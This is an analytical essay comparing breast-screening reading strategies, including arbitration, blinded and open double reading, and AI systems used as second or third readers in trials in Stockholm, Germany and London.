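English centres already use arbitration, so recalling only women flagged by both readers should be compared with arbitration as well as with a single reader. Cooper and colleagues report counts for 1,119,191 women in the trial. After arbitration, the centres recalled 45,768 women and found 9,656 cancers. Their counts imply that both readers had flagged about 38,300 women, including 8,470 of those with detected cancers. Recalling only the women flagged by both would have avoided about 7,400 recalls and missed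 1,186 of the cancers, or one for every six recalls avoided.

That is a poor trade-off by the programme's own standards. About one in seven first-reader flags in the same data led to a cancer diagnosis, so the extra women whom arbitration recalls are about as likely to have cancer as the women a first reader flags. Arbitrators find these extra women by reviewing some 38,000 disagreements, most of which they dismiss, whereas a two-flag rule dismisses all of them without further review.

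### How much the readers' errors overlap

Two readers may make the same errors because some images are hard or because the second reader copies the first. Blinding should prevent most copying, but the overlap in Quinn and colleagues' data is still large. If the two readers had erred independently, both would have flagged about 660 of the women without cancer, but both flagged 9,416. The resulting error correlation for these women is 0.56, close to the 0.60 that Gommers and colleagues' model implied for England.

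For women with cancer, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.80, but this figure is unreliable because it includes 2,504 cancers found only at the next screen, three years later. Many of these were probably invisible at the earlier screen, so both readers would have missed them even if they worked independently. If we exclude these cancers, assuming that neither reader flagged any of them, the correlation falls to 0.46.

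The two readers agreed on 96% of women because most mammograms are plainly normal, but when the first reader flagged a woman, the second agreed only 62% of the time. Quinn and colleagues also found that agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates. Such readers each appear to recall additional women, most of them healthy, whom the other does not. A two-flag rule removes those recalls, so it would have the most effect where readers recall many women.

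Tiredness could also cause shared errors. If two people read a batch in the same order, both reach the last mammograms when their attention may be flagging. CO-OPS tested this by having some pairs read each batch in opposite orders, which should have kept one reader fresh for every case. Kunar and colleagues report that individual readers recalled fewer women as a session went on, but that reversing the order had no effect on how many cancers the pair detected. The batches contained only about 40 cases, perhaps too few for attention to drop much. Kunar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in the laboratory with 1,000 images, which took volunteers about two hours, and again found no effect of reading order.

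### Cancers that only one reader flagged

Norwegian radiologists disagreed about a larger share of cancers. Hofvind, Geller and colleagues (2009), in *Screening-detected breast cancers*, examined 1,033,870 screenings, which detected 5,611 cancers. In 1,326 of these cases (23.6%), one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal.

In the same data, a second flag was strong evidence of cancer, which makes a two-flag rule tempting. The programme found cancer in 19.5% of the women whom both radiologists flagged and in 2.4% of those whom only one flagged. But women with one flag outnumbered women with two by about five to two, so a two-flag rule would miss nearly a quarter of the cancers found in flagged women.

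The comparable English share, calculated from Cooper and colleagues' counts, is 12%. Practice may explain some of the difference, because English readers must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while the median radiologist in Martiniussen and colleagues' later Norwegian study examined about 3,000. Also, a flag in England is a recommendation to recall, while in Norway it need not be.

As in England, the cancers on which readers disagree tend to be smaller and less advanced. In Martiniussen and colleagues' data, the invasive cancers flagged by only one reader had a median diameter of 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those flagged by both, and 16% had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 24%. Hofvind and colleagues found that microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium, were the only sign in 24.9% of the cancers flagged by one reader and 17.7% of those flagged by both.

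A flag from a single radiologist still matters. Martiniussen and colleagues also looked at women whom one radiologist had flagged but the consensus meeting had dismissed, and whose cancer then appeared before the next screen. Those tumours had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes, much like the interval cancers in women whom nobody had flagged. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because cancers that appear between screens tend to be fast-growing. Still, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high after a dismissal as after two normal readings.

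Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screens in a region of the Netherlands where either radiologist's flag led to recall, with no arbitration. The second reader added 612 recalls, of which 82 (about 13%) found a cancer, compared with 21% of the first reader's recalls. They considered the added recalls acceptable, but noted that earlier studies by Posso and colleagues, which had fewer screens and used arbitration, found similar detection rates with one reader and two.

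### When the second reader can see the first verdict

In open reading, unlike blinded reading, the second reader can look up the first reader's verdict. The same Dutch region compared the two methods in something close to an experiment, alternating between them monthly from July 2009 to July 2011, over 87,487 screens. As in Coolen and colleagues' study, a flag from either reader was enough for recall.

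| | Blinded reading | Open reading |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False positives | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Programme sensitivity | 83% | 76% |

Per 1,000 women, blinded reading detected 0.9 more cancers and led to 0.6 fewer interval cancers and 4.4 more recalls. The difference in detection alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in sensitivity, which also takes interval cancers into account, probably isn't (p = 0.01).

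The recall rule helps to explain the drop in sensitivity. When one reader's flag is enough to recall a woman, a second reader who copies the first reader's recall changes nothing, because the woman would have had tests anyway. Copying recalls therefore can't have lowered the sensitivity. Either the second readers flagged fewer of the women whom the first had cleared, or the first readers flagged fewer women.

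A follow-up analysis of 84,927 of these screens counted the disagreements. In the blinded months, 830 of the 1,452 recalled women had been flagged by only one reader, compared with 346 of 1,188 in the open months. *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* reports a similar drop in disagreements over findings of low suspicion, from 9.0 per 1,000 screens with blinded reading to 4.3 with open reading.

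Subtracting the disagreements leaves 622 women flagged by both readers in the blinded months and 842 in the open ones. The two groups of screens were similar in size, so a rule that required both flags would have recalled over a third more women under open reading. Under the rule the region used, open reading reduced recalls. Showing the second reader the first reader's verdict can therefore increase or reduce recalls, depending on the recall rule.

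Open reading also loses information that arbitration could have used. In the follow-up analysis, a third radiologist reviewed the disagreements retrospectively and decided which women to recall. With blinded reading and this simulated arbitration, the programme would have had a sensitivity of 76.0% and recalled 2.2% of women. Open reading without arbitration had the same sensitivity but recalled 2.8%. It had removed more than half of the disagreements that an arbitrator could have reviewed.

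Earlier Dutch practice loosely fits this pattern. In Duijm and colleagues' 2003–2006 study, second readers could see the first verdict but aimed not to look before deciding. They added 12% to the first readers' flags, compared with 21% in Coolen and colleagues' blinded study a decade later. Duijm and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the first verdict might have influenced the second readers. But between the two studies the programme also switched from film to digital images and began to recall far more women, so blinding may explain little of the difference.

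### The English comparison

Cooper and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded second reading in 1,119,191 women, 34% of whom had a blinded second reader. Their statistical model estimated that, when the first reader recommended recall at a woman's first screen, a blinded second reader agreed 69.8% of the time and an unblinded one 74.7%. They call this "alliterative bias", after a term that a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology used for cases where one radiologist's reading leads another to make the same mistake.

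After arbitration, the positive predictive value (the share of recalled women who had cancer) was 22.1% when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when not. Sensitivity was nearly the same, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without, so the extra recalls without blinding brought no visible benefit.

The effect of open reading is larger before arbitration. The table shows the results per 1,000 women, with the rows for two flags calculated from Cooper and colleagues' counts:

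| Per 1,000 women | Blinded second reader | Unblinded second reader |
|---|---|---|
| First reader flagged | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| Both readers flagged | 31.2 | 35.8 |
| Both flagged, and the programme found cancer | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancers found after arbitration | 8.8 | 8.6 |

Under a rule requiring both readers to flag a mammogram, open reading, in which the second reader sees the first's decision, would have recalled 15% more women than blinded reading without finding more cancers. About 21% of recalled women would have had cancer, compared with 25% under blinded reading. Two flags are weaker evidence than they appear when the second reader partly follows the first. At English centres that arbitrate only disagreements, a woman flagged by both readers also skips arbitration, the last check against an unnecessary recall.

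Influence doesn't explain all of the difference, though. First readers also flagged fewer women when the second reader was blinded (top row of the table), even though they had no earlier verdict to copy in either case. Their extra flags under open reading account for about a third of the gap in two-flag recalls. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may have read differently because they expected a colleague to see their verdict, or that independent reading may train people to read better. The simplest explanation is that the centres differed. Of the 43 centres, 14 used blinded reading and 23 used open reading, and the blinded ones may have had more experienced staff or different patients.

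Six centres used both methods, and among their 179,573 women the odds of recall were again lower with a blinded second reader, by about 12%. Limiting the comparison to these centres removes some of the differences between centres, but not all of the confounding. The software let the first reader choose whether reading was blinded and let the second reader change the setting, so the choice could still depend on who was reading. The Dutch programme's monthly schedule gives better evidence of cause, and readers there also agreed with a colleague's verdict more often when they could see it.

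### Influence or less effort

Among women whom the first reader had cleared at first screens in England, second readers flagged 2.33% when blinded to the first reading and 2.32% when not, so seeing a colleague's "normal" had no measurable effect. In the Netherlands, the lost sensitivity suggests that it did. One possible reason for the difference is that a Dutch second reader who disagreed sent the woman straight for tests, while an English one sent her to arbitration. Disagreeing may feel easier when somebody else will make the final decision.

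A second reader could come to agree with a recall in several ways, all of which produce the same verdict. A careful reader may treat the colleague's flag as evidence and accept weaker signs of cancer in the image, as the person paired with a fixed AI did in the previous section. A hurried reader may skip the search and copy the verdict. The flag may also make a reader look harder and find the faint mark that the colleague saw.

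Lower effort should be easiest to detect among the women the first reader cleared, since a second reader who barely looks will rarely find anything new there. The English figures therefore count against a general drop in effort under open reading. The Dutch figures are harder to interpret. Counting each reader's flag separately, the radiologists made 2,074 flags in the blinded months and 2,030 in the open ones, so they didn't become more reluctant to flag, but the two readers flagged the same woman more often. Second readers may have copied the first without looking, or they may have looked carefully and deferred to their colleague in doubtful cases.

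Data on how readers examined each mammogram, such as how long they spent on it or where they looked, could help separate these explanations. Cooper and colleagues had only the verdicts and the women's outcomes, so they could show that second readers agreed more often, but not how those readers had used the first verdict.

Even a blinded reader knows that a colleague reads the same mammogram, and may take less care as a result, which psychologists call social loafing. Comparing blinded with unblinded readers won't reveal this effect, because it would affect both groups.

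The estimates for a "first reader alone" have the same weakness, because all those readers had a partner. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn, as Yee reports, that a single reader might not perform like the first reader in a team. Coolen and colleagues say they can't be sure their radiologists would read the same way without the "safety net" of a second reader. If people take more care when nobody else will check, the 627 extra cancers in CO-OPS overstate what England gains by employing two readers.

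A laboratory can test people who really are alone. In Kunar and colleagues' first pair of experiments, volunteers searched images both alone and with a partner. The researchers told those who worked in separate rooms that another person would view the same images and that their answers would be combined. Response times did not differ significantly between the single and paired conditions, so there was no sign that having a partner made people cut their search short.

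The changes in threshold and discrimination are weaker evidence about effort. The pairs who read separately had a lower threshold than single readers and missed no masses. But because a report from either person counted, the pair's threshold would have fallen even if both had searched exactly as they would alone.

The evidence that pairs who sat together had better discrimination is weak. The Bayes factor was 2, meaning the data were only twice as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. If the gain is real, it probably applies more to consensus meetings than to open reading, because a second reader who opens a colleague's record may see little more than the verdict.

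The response times are also weak evidence that partners take equal care. The experiments were small, and the analysis covered only correct answers, so it left out the searches in which someone gave up too early and missed the mass. The volunteers who worked apart knew nothing about their partner's skill. A radiologist who has shared thousands of cases with a trusted colleague has much more reason to rely on them.

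## One radiologist and an AI in Stockholm

In the English, Norwegian and Dutch programmes, both readers were people, and they often raised the same false alarms. An AI may raise different ones. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists during ordinary screening. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 55,581 women aged 40 to 74.

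### Three readers for every woman

Two radiologists and the AI read each mammogram independently. The AI, a commercial system from Lunit, gave each examination a score for abnormality and flagged it if the score passed a threshold fixed before the trial. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion, in which two radiologists, who weren't always the original readers, decided whether to recall the woman. In the discussion, the radiologists could see the AI's score and an outline around anything it had marked.

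Because all three readers examined every woman's images, the researchers could work out what a smaller team would have found. If only the second radiologist flagged a woman who turned out to have cancer, her cancer counts as found by a team of two radiologists. It doesn't count for a team of the first radiologist and the AI, since neither would have sent her to the consensus discussion. The comparison uses the same women, images and consensus decisions for every team, so the results can't be explained by differences between hospitals or patients, which complicated the English comparison of blinded and open reading.

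The drawback is that participants in the consensus discussion always had more information than a smaller team would have given them. Even the results for two radiologists come from discussions in which the AI's output was on the screen, which isn't normal practice. As in England, every radiologist had a human partner, so the results can't show how carefully a radiologist would read with only an AI.

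### What each team found

In each row of this table, one flag is enough to send a woman to the consensus discussion, which then decides on recall.

| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| First radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

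The radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 9%. The trial was designed only to show that the radiologist and the AI wouldn't find 15% fewer. They flagged 21% more women than the two radiologists did, but 4% fewer were recalled after the consensus discussion.

Subtracting one row from the other shows how replacing the second radiologist with the AI produced more flags but fewer recalls. The change added 1,898 women whom only the AI flagged, of whom the consensus recalled 87 and 19 had cancer. It removed 1,030 women whom only the second radiologist flagged, of whom the consensus recalled 160 and 8 had cancer. The net result was 868 more flags, 73 fewer recalls and 11 more cancers detected.

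The extra flags take radiologists some time, but much less than the AI saves. Dembrower and colleagues calculate that for every 100,000 women screened, replacing one radiologist with the AI saves 100,000 readings and adds 1,562 consensus discussions.

These results depend on the AI's threshold. The researchers chose it using 6,625 older examinations, with the aim that a radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The gain in the trial was larger, and they concluded that a threshold set on old images may need to be adjusted repeatedly once the system is in use.

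The name "AI alone" is slightly misleading, because the AI couldn't recall anyone by itself. A woman in that row went for tests only if the AI flagged her and two radiologists then agreed, so the rule already required both the AI and humans to agree. Compared with using two radiologists as first readers, it cut recalls by 47% and found four fewer cancers.

A programme that really worked this way might get different results, because the radiologists in the discussion also knew whether their colleagues had flagged the woman. Without knowing this, they might have recalled fewer of the women a colleague had also flagged, and more of the women two colleagues had cleared.

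### If the AI and a radiologist must both flag

The trial didn't test a rule under which a woman reaches the consensus discussion only if the AI and at least one of the two radiologists flag her. But the published totals are enough to calculate its results, by the principle of inclusion and exclusion. Adding the AI's recalls to the radiologists' recalls counts the women whom both had flagged twice, so subtracting the total for all three readers leaves exactly those women:

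- recalls: 861 + 1,629 − 1,716 = 774
- cancers: 246 + 250 − 269 = 227

The same method divides all the flagged women into three groups.

| Who flagged the woman | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,898 | 87 | 19 |
| One or both radiologists, but not the AI | 2,840 | 855 | 23 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 | 227 |

When a flag from any reader was enough, the hospital recalled 1,716 women and found 269 cancers. Requiring flags from both a human and the AI would have prevented 900 false recalls but missed 42 of the cancers, or about 21 false recalls prevented for each cancer missed.

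That average combines two vetoes with very different results. If a hospital that already has two radiologists requires the AI to agree with a flag, it avoids 832 false recalls and misses 23 more cancers, a ratio of 36 to 1. If it instead relies on the AI for first readings and requires a radiologist to agree, it avoids only 68 false recalls and misses 19 more cancers, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. The consensus discussion had already dismissed 95% of the flags that came from the AI alone, so a human veto had few false recalls left to prevent.

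The calculation leaves every consensus decision unchanged. Under a real two-flag rule, the radiologists would have known that both a person and the AI had flagged each case before them, and might have recalled more cases.

The count also leaves out cancers that nobody flagged and those that the consensus dismissed, because only recalled women had the tests that could confirm a cancer. The 227 cancers are therefore 84% of those found, not a sensitivity of 84%. The researchers had chosen the AI's threshold for a rule that needed only one reader to flag a case, so lowering it to suit a rule that needs both could recover some of the 23 cancers that the AI failed to flag.

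### A third reader in Germany

A German study allows the same calculation with a different AI, Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women at six sites of one screening unit. Two of the unit's ten radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case went to a consensus meeting, where the AI's findings were available, if either radiologist rated it suspicious or the AI gave it the highest of its ten risk scores.

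| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| One radiologist and AI (estimate) | 1,848 | 704 | 110 |
| AI alone | 1,223 | 424 | 102 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

Adding the AI to two radiologists found ten more cancers but also led to 149 more recalls. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have found about five more cancers than two radiologists did, with 32% more flags and 2% more recalls. That gain in cancers is similar in size to Stockholm's, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.3), and in Stockholm recalls fell.

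The estimate is also less direct than the Swedish one, because Dembrower and colleagues used the actual first reader's verdicts, while Lehnen and colleagues averaged their ten radiologists into one hypothetical reader. Lehnen and colleagues also warn that the radiologists learned the AI's results at the consensus meetings, which may have influenced how they read later mammograms.

If a recall had required flags from both the AI and at least one radiologist, the German unit would have recalled 275 women and found 92 cancers. That is 540 fewer false recalls and 23 fewer cancers found than when any single flag was enough. The unit would have avoided about 23 false recalls for each additional cancer missed, close to Stockholm's 21.

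The missed cancers may not be equally dangerous. Nine of the ten that only the AI flagged were invasive, and all nine were of a hormone-sensitive type that usually grows slowly. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that finding more of these could increase overdiagnosis. The 13 cancers that only radiologists flagged included four triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type. On those figures, a count of missed cancers understates the harm of letting the AI veto radiologists.

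But the numbers are very small, and the Stockholm data don't show the same contrast. By subtraction, 5 of the 19 cancers that only the AI flagged there were invasive tumours that were larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes, and so were 4 of the 23 that it didn't flag.

### Which second approval is better

In 2025, the Stockholm researchers published a more detailed breakdown, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues), which grouped the flagged women by which readers had flagged them.

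| Who flagged the woman | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

This analysis covers 54,991 women instead of 55,581, so its totals differ from the trial's. The difference is only 590 women, but it comes with 513 fewer flags and 34 fewer cancers, so the women left out were far from typical. (The recalls in the table also add up to 1,353, five more than the stated total.)

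The breakdown can be used to compare a rule that requires two radiologists to flag a woman with one that requires a radiologist and the AI to flag her. The calculation below assumes that each radiologist flagged half of the women whom only one radiologist flagged. The German figures are for the average reader in Lehnen and colleagues' study. In every row, the final decision is still made in the consensus discussion.

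| Flags needed | Stockholm: recalls | Stockholm: cancers | Germany: recalls | Germany: cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,014 | 181 | 494 | 88 |
| Two radiologists | 760 | 146 | 299 | 71 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 522 | 168 | 214 | 80 |

In both countries, requiring the AI to agree with a radiologist's recall worked better than requiring a second radiologist to agree. It prevented more recalls and missed fewer cancers. Requiring the AI's agreement avoided about 35 false recalls for each additional cancer missed in Stockholm and 34 in Germany, compared with only 6 and 10, respectively, when a second radiologist had to agree.

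The AI recognised most of the cancers that radiologists did but raised different false alarms, which is the ideal combination for a conjunctive rule. It flagged 217 of the 235 cancers found in Stockholm, compared with 181 for the average radiologist. Among women with no cancer found, errors correlated at about 0.22 between a radiologist and the AI, compared with 0.42 between two radiologists.

Both figures may slightly overstate the AI's performance. The people in the consensus discussion could see what the AI had marked, which may have helped them find cancers where it agreed with a radiologist.

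### Did the consensus discount the AI?

Women flagged only by a radiologist were three times as likely to be recalled by the Stockholm consensus discussion as women flagged only by the AI. Among the women recalled, however, those flagged only by the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer. Grimm's (2025) editorial on the follow-up is titled *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

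When they published the main results, Dembrower and colleagues had already suggested that knowing two colleagues had found nothing suspicious "nudged" the consensus towards dismissing the AI's flag. In the follow-up, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they described a "differential reliance" on colleagues and the AI. But they added that mistrust might not be the cause, since the AI may flag signs less obvious to a radiologist.

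The 22% cancer rate among recalled women doesn't show how well the radiologists chose whom to recall, because it leaves out the women they sent home. In consensus, they dismissed 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. The rate would be the same whether none of those women had cancer or 50 did, but in the first case the radiologists picked out the right 86 women with great skill, and in the second they missed most of the cancers that the AI had found.

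A high rate can also mean that the reviewers were strict about whom they recalled. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian programme in which an extra radiologist reviewed women whom the AI had flagged but ordinary double reading had not recalled. In the first pilot, the reviewer recalled six of these women (1.5%), and all six had cancer. In routine use, reviewers recalled 4.0%, and 23% of those had cancer. The later reviewers may have been just as good at reading mammograms but more willing to recall women, and the programme had also changed the AI's threshold in the meantime.

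Whether the Stockholm consensus was too strict depends on how likely cancer was in the most suspicious women it dismissed, and the average among those it recalled is little help in estimating that. The low averages for radiologists' flags are more informative. Of the women whom both radiologists flagged and the AI didn't, the consensus recalled 57% and found cancer in only 2.5% of those recalled. If it recalled the most suspicious cases first, the least suspicious woman it recalled was even less likely to have cancer. The data are therefore better evidence that the consensus was lenient towards colleagues than that it was unfair to the AI.

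Several other programmes have recorded what happened when only the AI flagged a woman for recall, which allows some comparison. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe a programme in Aberdeen where people reviewed the AI's flags much as they did in Hungary. The German row below comes from subtracting Lehnen and colleagues' totals.

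| Programme | AI flags reviewed | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |
| Hungary (routine use) | 1,186 | 4.0% | 23% | 9 |
| Germany | 861 | 17.3% | 7% | 12 |

(The Aberdeen and Hungarian figures include some women whom a radiologist had flagged but arbitration had dismissed.)

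The German meetings recalled almost four times as large a share of these women as the Stockholm consensus did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If the Stockholm radiologists had been dismissing large numbers of cancers that further tests could confirm, the German meetings should have found many more. This is weak evidence against the idea that the Stockholm radiologists badly underrated the AI, because the programmes used different AI systems and thresholds and screened different women, and the German figure is based on ten cancers.

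Reviewers may also have good reasons to overrule an AI. The consensus reviewers in Stockholm looked at each woman's medical history as well as her images. In Aberdeen, the most common reason for dismissing the AI's flag, in 54% of cases, was that earlier mammograms had looked much the same. In another 30%, the reviewers judged what the AI had flagged to be benign.

The Aberdeen reviewers did not ignore the AI either. Four of the 11 additional cancers they found were in women whom arbitration had cleared before the AI's flag prompted another review.

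They worked quickly, spending 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flags, when an ordinary reading takes about a minute. They recalled 0.8% of the women in those quick reviews, compared with 16.7% when they spent one to two minutes. That pattern would appear if obvious false alarms were quick to dismiss, but also if hurried reviewers missed things. The times alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the Stockholm trial didn't report how long its discussions took.

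Interval cancers would be better evidence. If the women whom the Stockholm reviewers dismissed at consensus after an AI flag later develop cancer more often than those they dismissed after a radiologist's flag, the reviewers were applying a stricter standard to the AI. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up for such cases but had not reported it when the 2025 analysis appeared. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* already reports outcomes of this kind from English screening records. In that study, arbitrators overruled the AI's flags on some women whose cancers were found only later.

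## An AI as second reader in London, with people arbitrating

Studying old mammograms is a quicker way to learn what happens to women whom an AI flags but arbitrators clear, because the women's later diagnoses are already on record. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016. They compared the two people who originally read each mammogram with a pair in which Google's AI replaced the second reader and the first reader's original verdict stayed.

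Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases afresh, 3,449 for the human team and 5,283 for the team with the AI. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care. The analysis left out 4,354 women whose mammograms the AI could not process, for example because of implants, and 44 with incomplete or conflicting records. It included the other 45,602 women in both arms.

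Earlier studies had to simulate arbitration. When the AI disagreed with the first reader on a case that had never gone to arbitration, the *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used the second reader's original verdict. That verdict always matched the first reader's, so the AI could never cause the recall of a woman whom both readers had cleared. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, instead gave a simulated arbitrator roughly the same sensitivity and specificity as the real ones. This assumes that people judge an AI's flags as accurately as they judge a colleague's.

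### Why sensitivity is close to 50%

Warren and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the screen, which is long enough to include her next screen three years later. Of the 723 women who met that definition, 352 had a cancer found at the original screen, 136 had an interval cancer, and 235 had a cancer found at the next screen.

The original programme found only 352 of the cancers, so its sensitivity by this count was 49%. A reading team that scores about 50% therefore does roughly as well as the programme did. Many of the other cancers were probably invisible at the time or had not yet formed.

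The definition also favors the human team. A cancer could count as screen-detected only if one of the two original readers had flagged it, so before arbitration the human team had caught all 352 of those cancers. The AI could do better only on the cancers that were found later.

### What arbitration removed

When a flag from either reader counted, the team with the AI had a sensitivity of 65.4% and a specificity of 88.2%, compared with 55.7% and 91.3% for two humans. After arbitration the teams were nearly equal, at 49.2% and 96.8% with the AI and 48.0% and 96.5% without it. The published percentages imply these numbers of women:

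| | All women | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancer | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| No cancer | 44,879 | about 3,900 | about 1,600 | about 5,300 | about 1,400 |

Before arbitration, the team with the AI had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that were found later, 73 more than the all-human team. After arbitration, the difference was 10 cancers.

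As in Stockholm, arbitration acted as a second required approval for the AI's flags. It removed most of the false positives and some of the true positives. Arbitration avoided about 33 false positives for each woman with cancer it dismissed when the AI was the second reader, compared with about 41 when both readers were human.

Estimates that leave out arbitration can therefore be misleading. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same AI at five English screening services, including these two. They calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20%, but they counted cancers before arbitration. After arbitration in London, cancer was detected in nine more women, a gain of under 3% that could easily be due to chance.

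Warren and colleagues concluded that the AI was "noninferior", meaning that sensitivity and specificity did not fall by as much as five percentage points. That margin is generous for specificity, because a fall of almost five points would have more than doubled the number of healthy women recalled. The actual difference in specificity was 0.3 points in the AI's favour, so the AI would also have been noninferior under a much stricter margin.

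### The 93 dismissed cancers

The arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags for 93 women who had cancer by the 39-month definition. Thirteen of the cancers were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen.

A correct flag can still rest on the wrong evidence. The AI drew boxes around whatever it found suspicious, and for 84 of the 93 women, specialists outside the arbitration study had recorded where the cancer was or later appeared:

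- In 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere.
- In 4 women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
- In 36, it had not marked the cancer at all.

So the AI had marked a cancer in 48 of the 84 women, or 57%. In the other 36, the arbitrators judged the area the AI had marked to be harmless, and they may well have been right. If they had recalled those women, further tests might have found the cancer by luck, or might have cleared the marked area, and the women would have gone home reassured.

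The published figures also show how well the arbitrators separated the AI's correct flags from its false ones. The AI flagged about 332 of the screen-detected cancers, and arbitrators dismissed 13 of those flags (4%). It flagged about 105 of the cancers that surfaced later, and they dismissed 80 (76%). Among women without cancer, they dismissed 2,307 of its 3,124 flags (74%). A flagged woman whose cancer would surface later was therefore no more likely to be recalled than a flagged woman without cancer, and the arbitrators' d′ for these cancers was close to zero.

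Distrust of the AI explains little of this. By subtraction, the first reader alone had flagged another 19 of the later cancers, and arbitrators dismissed 13 of those too (68%). The numbers are small, and the AI's 105 include some women whom the first reader had also flagged, which should have made arbitrators more likely to recall them. Still, the gap between the AI and the first reader is much narrower than in Stockholm, where women flagged only by one radiologist were recalled after consensus discussion three times as often as women flagged only by the AI.

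### Whether dismissing them was a mistake

The 13 screen-detected cancers are the clearest mistakes, since the original staff had looked at the same images, recalled the women and found the cancers. But the new arbitrators also dismissed 26 screen-detected cancers when they reviewed the human team's cases, which shows that two panels of qualified people can disagree about a visible cancer with no AI involved.

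Whether arbitrators could have caught the later cancers depends on what a person could have seen on the mammograms. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, reviewed 120 Norwegian interval cancers to which a different AI had given its highest risk score at the previous screen. The AI had marked the right place in 93 of them. Four radiologists, who knew the diagnosis and where to look, found an obvious abnormality in only 13 of those 93 and a subtle but significant one in another 12. About a fifth of the 120 were therefore plausible recalls.

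The proportion may be higher with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in layers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists found an obvious or significant sign in 18 of 46 interval cancers. The study's AI correctly marked 16 of the 46 and marked the wrong place in 11.

An AI may also respond to real signs of cancer that people can't see. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) looked back at 61 cancers that at least one of two AI systems had ranked in its top 10% of risk at both of the previous two screens. Four years before diagnosis, the two systems had marked the right place in 61% and 57% of the cancers they ranked this highly. Two radiologists who knew the outcome classed 89% of those correctly marked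 mammograms as showing nothing, or nothing specific enough to make recall likely.

An arbitrator who recalls women only when the image looks suspicious will reject nearly all such flags. That is reasonable based on the image alone, but it ignores the AI's evidence. To use that evidence, the arbitrator would have to recall some women because of the AI's track record, despite seeing nothing wrong.

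The London arbitrators had little basis for doing so. They saw the AI's boxes but not its scores, so a box that had barely passed the threshold looked the same as one the AI rated almost certain. They also saw the first reader's notes, which recorded a normal mammogram for any woman flagged only by the AI. Only one of the arbitrators had used an AI before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases with answers.

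The arbitrators also had information that the AI lacked, because it did not analyse earlier mammograms. Three-quarters of the 93 dismissed women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the AI team's arbitrated cases. If a spot looks the same as it did three years ago, a reader has good reason to think it harmless. The arbitrators reported that the earlier images changed their decision in about two-thirds of the dismissed cases that had them, but the figure for all arbitrated cases with earlier images was almost as high, at 60%.

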